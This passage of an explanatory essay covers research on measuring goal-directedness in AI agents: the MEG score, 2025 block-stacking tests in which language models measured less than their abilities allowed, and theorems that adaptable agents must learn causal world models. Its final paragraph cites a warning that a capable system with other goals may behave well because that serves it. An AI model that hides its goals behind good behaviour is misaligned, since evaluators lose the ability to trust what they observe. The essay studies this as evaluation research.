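Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best-fitting optimiser also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Random choice gives −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

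Jones also scores 0.69 for his full utility, because he always takes the uniquely best decision. If we explain his behaviour by a preference about the grass alone, his score falls to about 0.11. A fixed preference for wet grass can't explain why he leaves the sprinkler off when the forecast is rain. Yet he has an instrumental control incentive on the grass under both forecasts. A system can therefore use a variable as a means without appearing to have it as a goal.

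MacDermott and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the intermediate variables d-separate the decision from the target. The system must then appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variables as towards the target, if we allow any utility function over each. The proof takes a utility function over the target and replaces it with its expected value given the intermediate variables. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so both predict the same behaviour. The grass doesn't meet the condition, because Jones's decision also affects his utility through the cost of water.

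They tested MEG in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a corner without the wind blowing it off a cliff. The agent's score for the best-fitting utility function was 26.1 when it chose randomly 10% of the time and 2.9 when it chose randomly half the time. Scores can be much higher than the mouse's because they add up over an agent's decisions.

In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to three and trained an optimal agent for each version. The agent's MEG score for its actual reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies succeed. But its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed above 32, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if it wanted only those. MEG can therefore attribute a narrower goal to a system than the one its designers rewarded.

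MEG also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the grid. An agent that reliably brings about the worst outcome also scores as highly as one that reliably brings about the best.

### Unable or not trying

If a recommender never changes its users' opinions, it may be unable to, or it may not be using an ability that it has. MEG doesn't distinguish these cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to do so by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

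(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times. Each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of four readings by about 0.5 cm.

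Suppose a model builds a tower from two of four blocks. Two random blocks make a tower averaging 15 cm, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If the model measured the blocks as well as it could, its towers might average 16.8 cm. If they actually average 16.2 cm, its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) ≈ 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

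To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each step separately. For instance, they asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made errors of the same size in the full task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

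Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built its towers without doing so. Most models scored below 1, especially on tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1.

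In a diagram of this task, the decision to measure affects the tower through the model's estimates of the heights. Measuring carries no penalty, so an optimal agent would keep doing it. The models understood that measuring would help and were able to do it, but they still stopped early. A prediction based on the diagram would therefore have overestimated how much they would measure.

Some of the shortfall might come from the longer conversation rather than a lack of effort. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length didn't fully explain the shortfall. An encouraging prompt also improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance, but not to the level its abilities would allow.

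The score still doesn't measure a model's commitment to all its goals. Developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that stops measuring may be pursuing brevity. The tests date from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how thoroughly newer models pursue their tasks.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Even a capable system that pursues clicks might not have learned that opinions affect clicks. But the theorems in *Robust agents learn causal world models* imply that some systems must have learned such relationships. The essay *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition that if an agent can keep its utility high when many parts of the world change, it must have learned how the direct causes of utility work, how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

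The main theorem considers an agent that makes one decision and is told how its environment has changed. Each change either replaces a variable's value with a function of that value, for example by fixing or reversing it, or randomly mixes several such replacements. If the agent responds optimally to every such change, then in almost all models that meet the theorem's assumptions, an observer who knows the utility function can use the agent's policies to work out the graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of utility.

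For a simple case, suppose Jones decides whether to wear a raincoat. Wearing it is worth 6 whatever the weather. Going without is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so he should wear the coat if the chance of rain is above 0.4. An observer doesn't know the normal chance of rain, p, but can ask what Jones would do if a wizard made it rain with probability q and otherwise left the weather alone. The chance of rain would then be q + (1 − q)p. If Jones switches to wearing the coat at q = 0.25, we have

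0.25 + 0.75p = 0.4,

so p = 0.2. Jones's choices reveal the chance of rain even though nobody asked him about it. The general proof also looks for the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

The theorem requires that some change to the environment would alter the best decision. Otherwise the agent could always do the same thing and wouldn't need to know anything. It also requires the variables to include every common cause, and the decision to affect utility with no other variable in between.

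This last assumption is a serious limitation for our purposes, because any variable an agent uses as a means lies between its decision and its utility. The theorem doesn't cover Jones's original problem, for example, since his decision affects utility through the grass. The assumption was made mainly to simplify the proofs and was expected to be removable. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version that allows the agent's actions to affect its environment. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) also drops the assumption and gives an algorithm for recovering the causal model from the agent.

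Real agents aren't optimal, so *Robust agents learn causal world models* also covers agents that lose a little utility after each change in their environment. When that loss is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, but an observer may be unable to detect weak causal links. An agent that adapts to only some changes may have learned only part of the graph. So we can't conclude that a recommender has learned how opinions affect clicks just because it performs well on its usual users. It would also have to perform well when those opinions, and whatever influences them, changed.

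The recovered model predicts the results of interventions, but as the hydrangea example showed, this isn't always enough to tell whether an agent has an instrumental control incentive.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that adapt to new goals instead of new environments. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent fully observes. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

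If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

To make the estimate, the observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing, and a competent agent will usually pursue the one it is more likely to achieve. The observer can estimate the probability by varying the goals until the agent's choice changes.

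For example, if P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most about 0.105. With n = 201, the limit is half that. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned a more accurate model. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.001 and n = 51, the error can be as large as 0.0067, more than six times the probability itself. A competent agent might therefore be unaware of a route to its goal that rarely works.

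Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to random behaviour.

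An agent that handles many goals may still know less about causes than one that handles many environments. Suppose the state consists of two variables, X and Y, that always change together. The agent can plan for any goal using the probabilities of the next state, but it generally can't tell from them whether X affects Y or Y affects X. It needs to know this only if someone might intervene on one of them separately. Richens and colleagues also stress that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

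They also prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate goals without having learned such a model. In Krueger's prisoner's dilemma, each learner's policy was a single number, its probability of defecting, so it couldn't represent how one round affects the next. Large populations still learned to cooperate, because cooperators tended to do better when the outer loop compared them. A system can therefore behave as we would predict from the incentive without representing that a variable matters, if its training has favoured behaviour that works through that variable.

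### Telling a means from a habit

A system may influence a variable because doing so serves its utility, because it has formed a habit, or because someone told it to. Psychologists use a test called devaluation to help separate these reasons. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat as much as it wants. A rat that presses the lever to get food will now press less, but one that presses out of habit will keep pressing.

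The equivalent test for a control incentive would leave the system able to influence X but stop X from affecting its utility. Everything else, including the instructions, would stay the same. The system would need to be told about the change or have a chance to learn about it. If it then stopped influencing X, that would be good evidence that it had been using X as a means.

Context swapping comes close to this design. It left the current rewards and each move's effect on the next round unchanged, but gave the later benefit to another learner. Cooperation then largely disappeared, so the benefit to the original learner must have been sustaining it. However, each learner had to train under the new arrangement, so the experiment tested the whole training process and doesn't show that a finished policy would respond in the same way.

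Ward and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 come less close, because the sentences they added to the prompts may have changed other things besides the outcomes those sentences guaranteed.

The block experiments from 2025 compare measuring as a goal with measuring as a means, which helps detect a lack of effort. But they don't include a version in which the heights make no difference to the task. The instructions also tell the model that repeated measurements can improve its estimates, so a model that measures a block several times may just be following that hint. Everitt and colleagues also note that weaker models sometimes get stuck repeating the same action, which looks like persistence.

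Researchers could add a version where the model must stack two blocks chosen for it, with the same measuring action and the same hint. A model that measured just as often in this version would be acting from habit or following the hint. One that measured only when the heights affected its score would be treating measurement as a means to a higher score.

Behaviour in such tests still needs careful interpretation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with other goals may find it useful to behave well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might eventually identify a system's goals from the algorithms its network has learned. They consider behavioural measures more practical for now, and propose combining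 the two approaches by measuring how goal-directed a network is towards its own hidden states.
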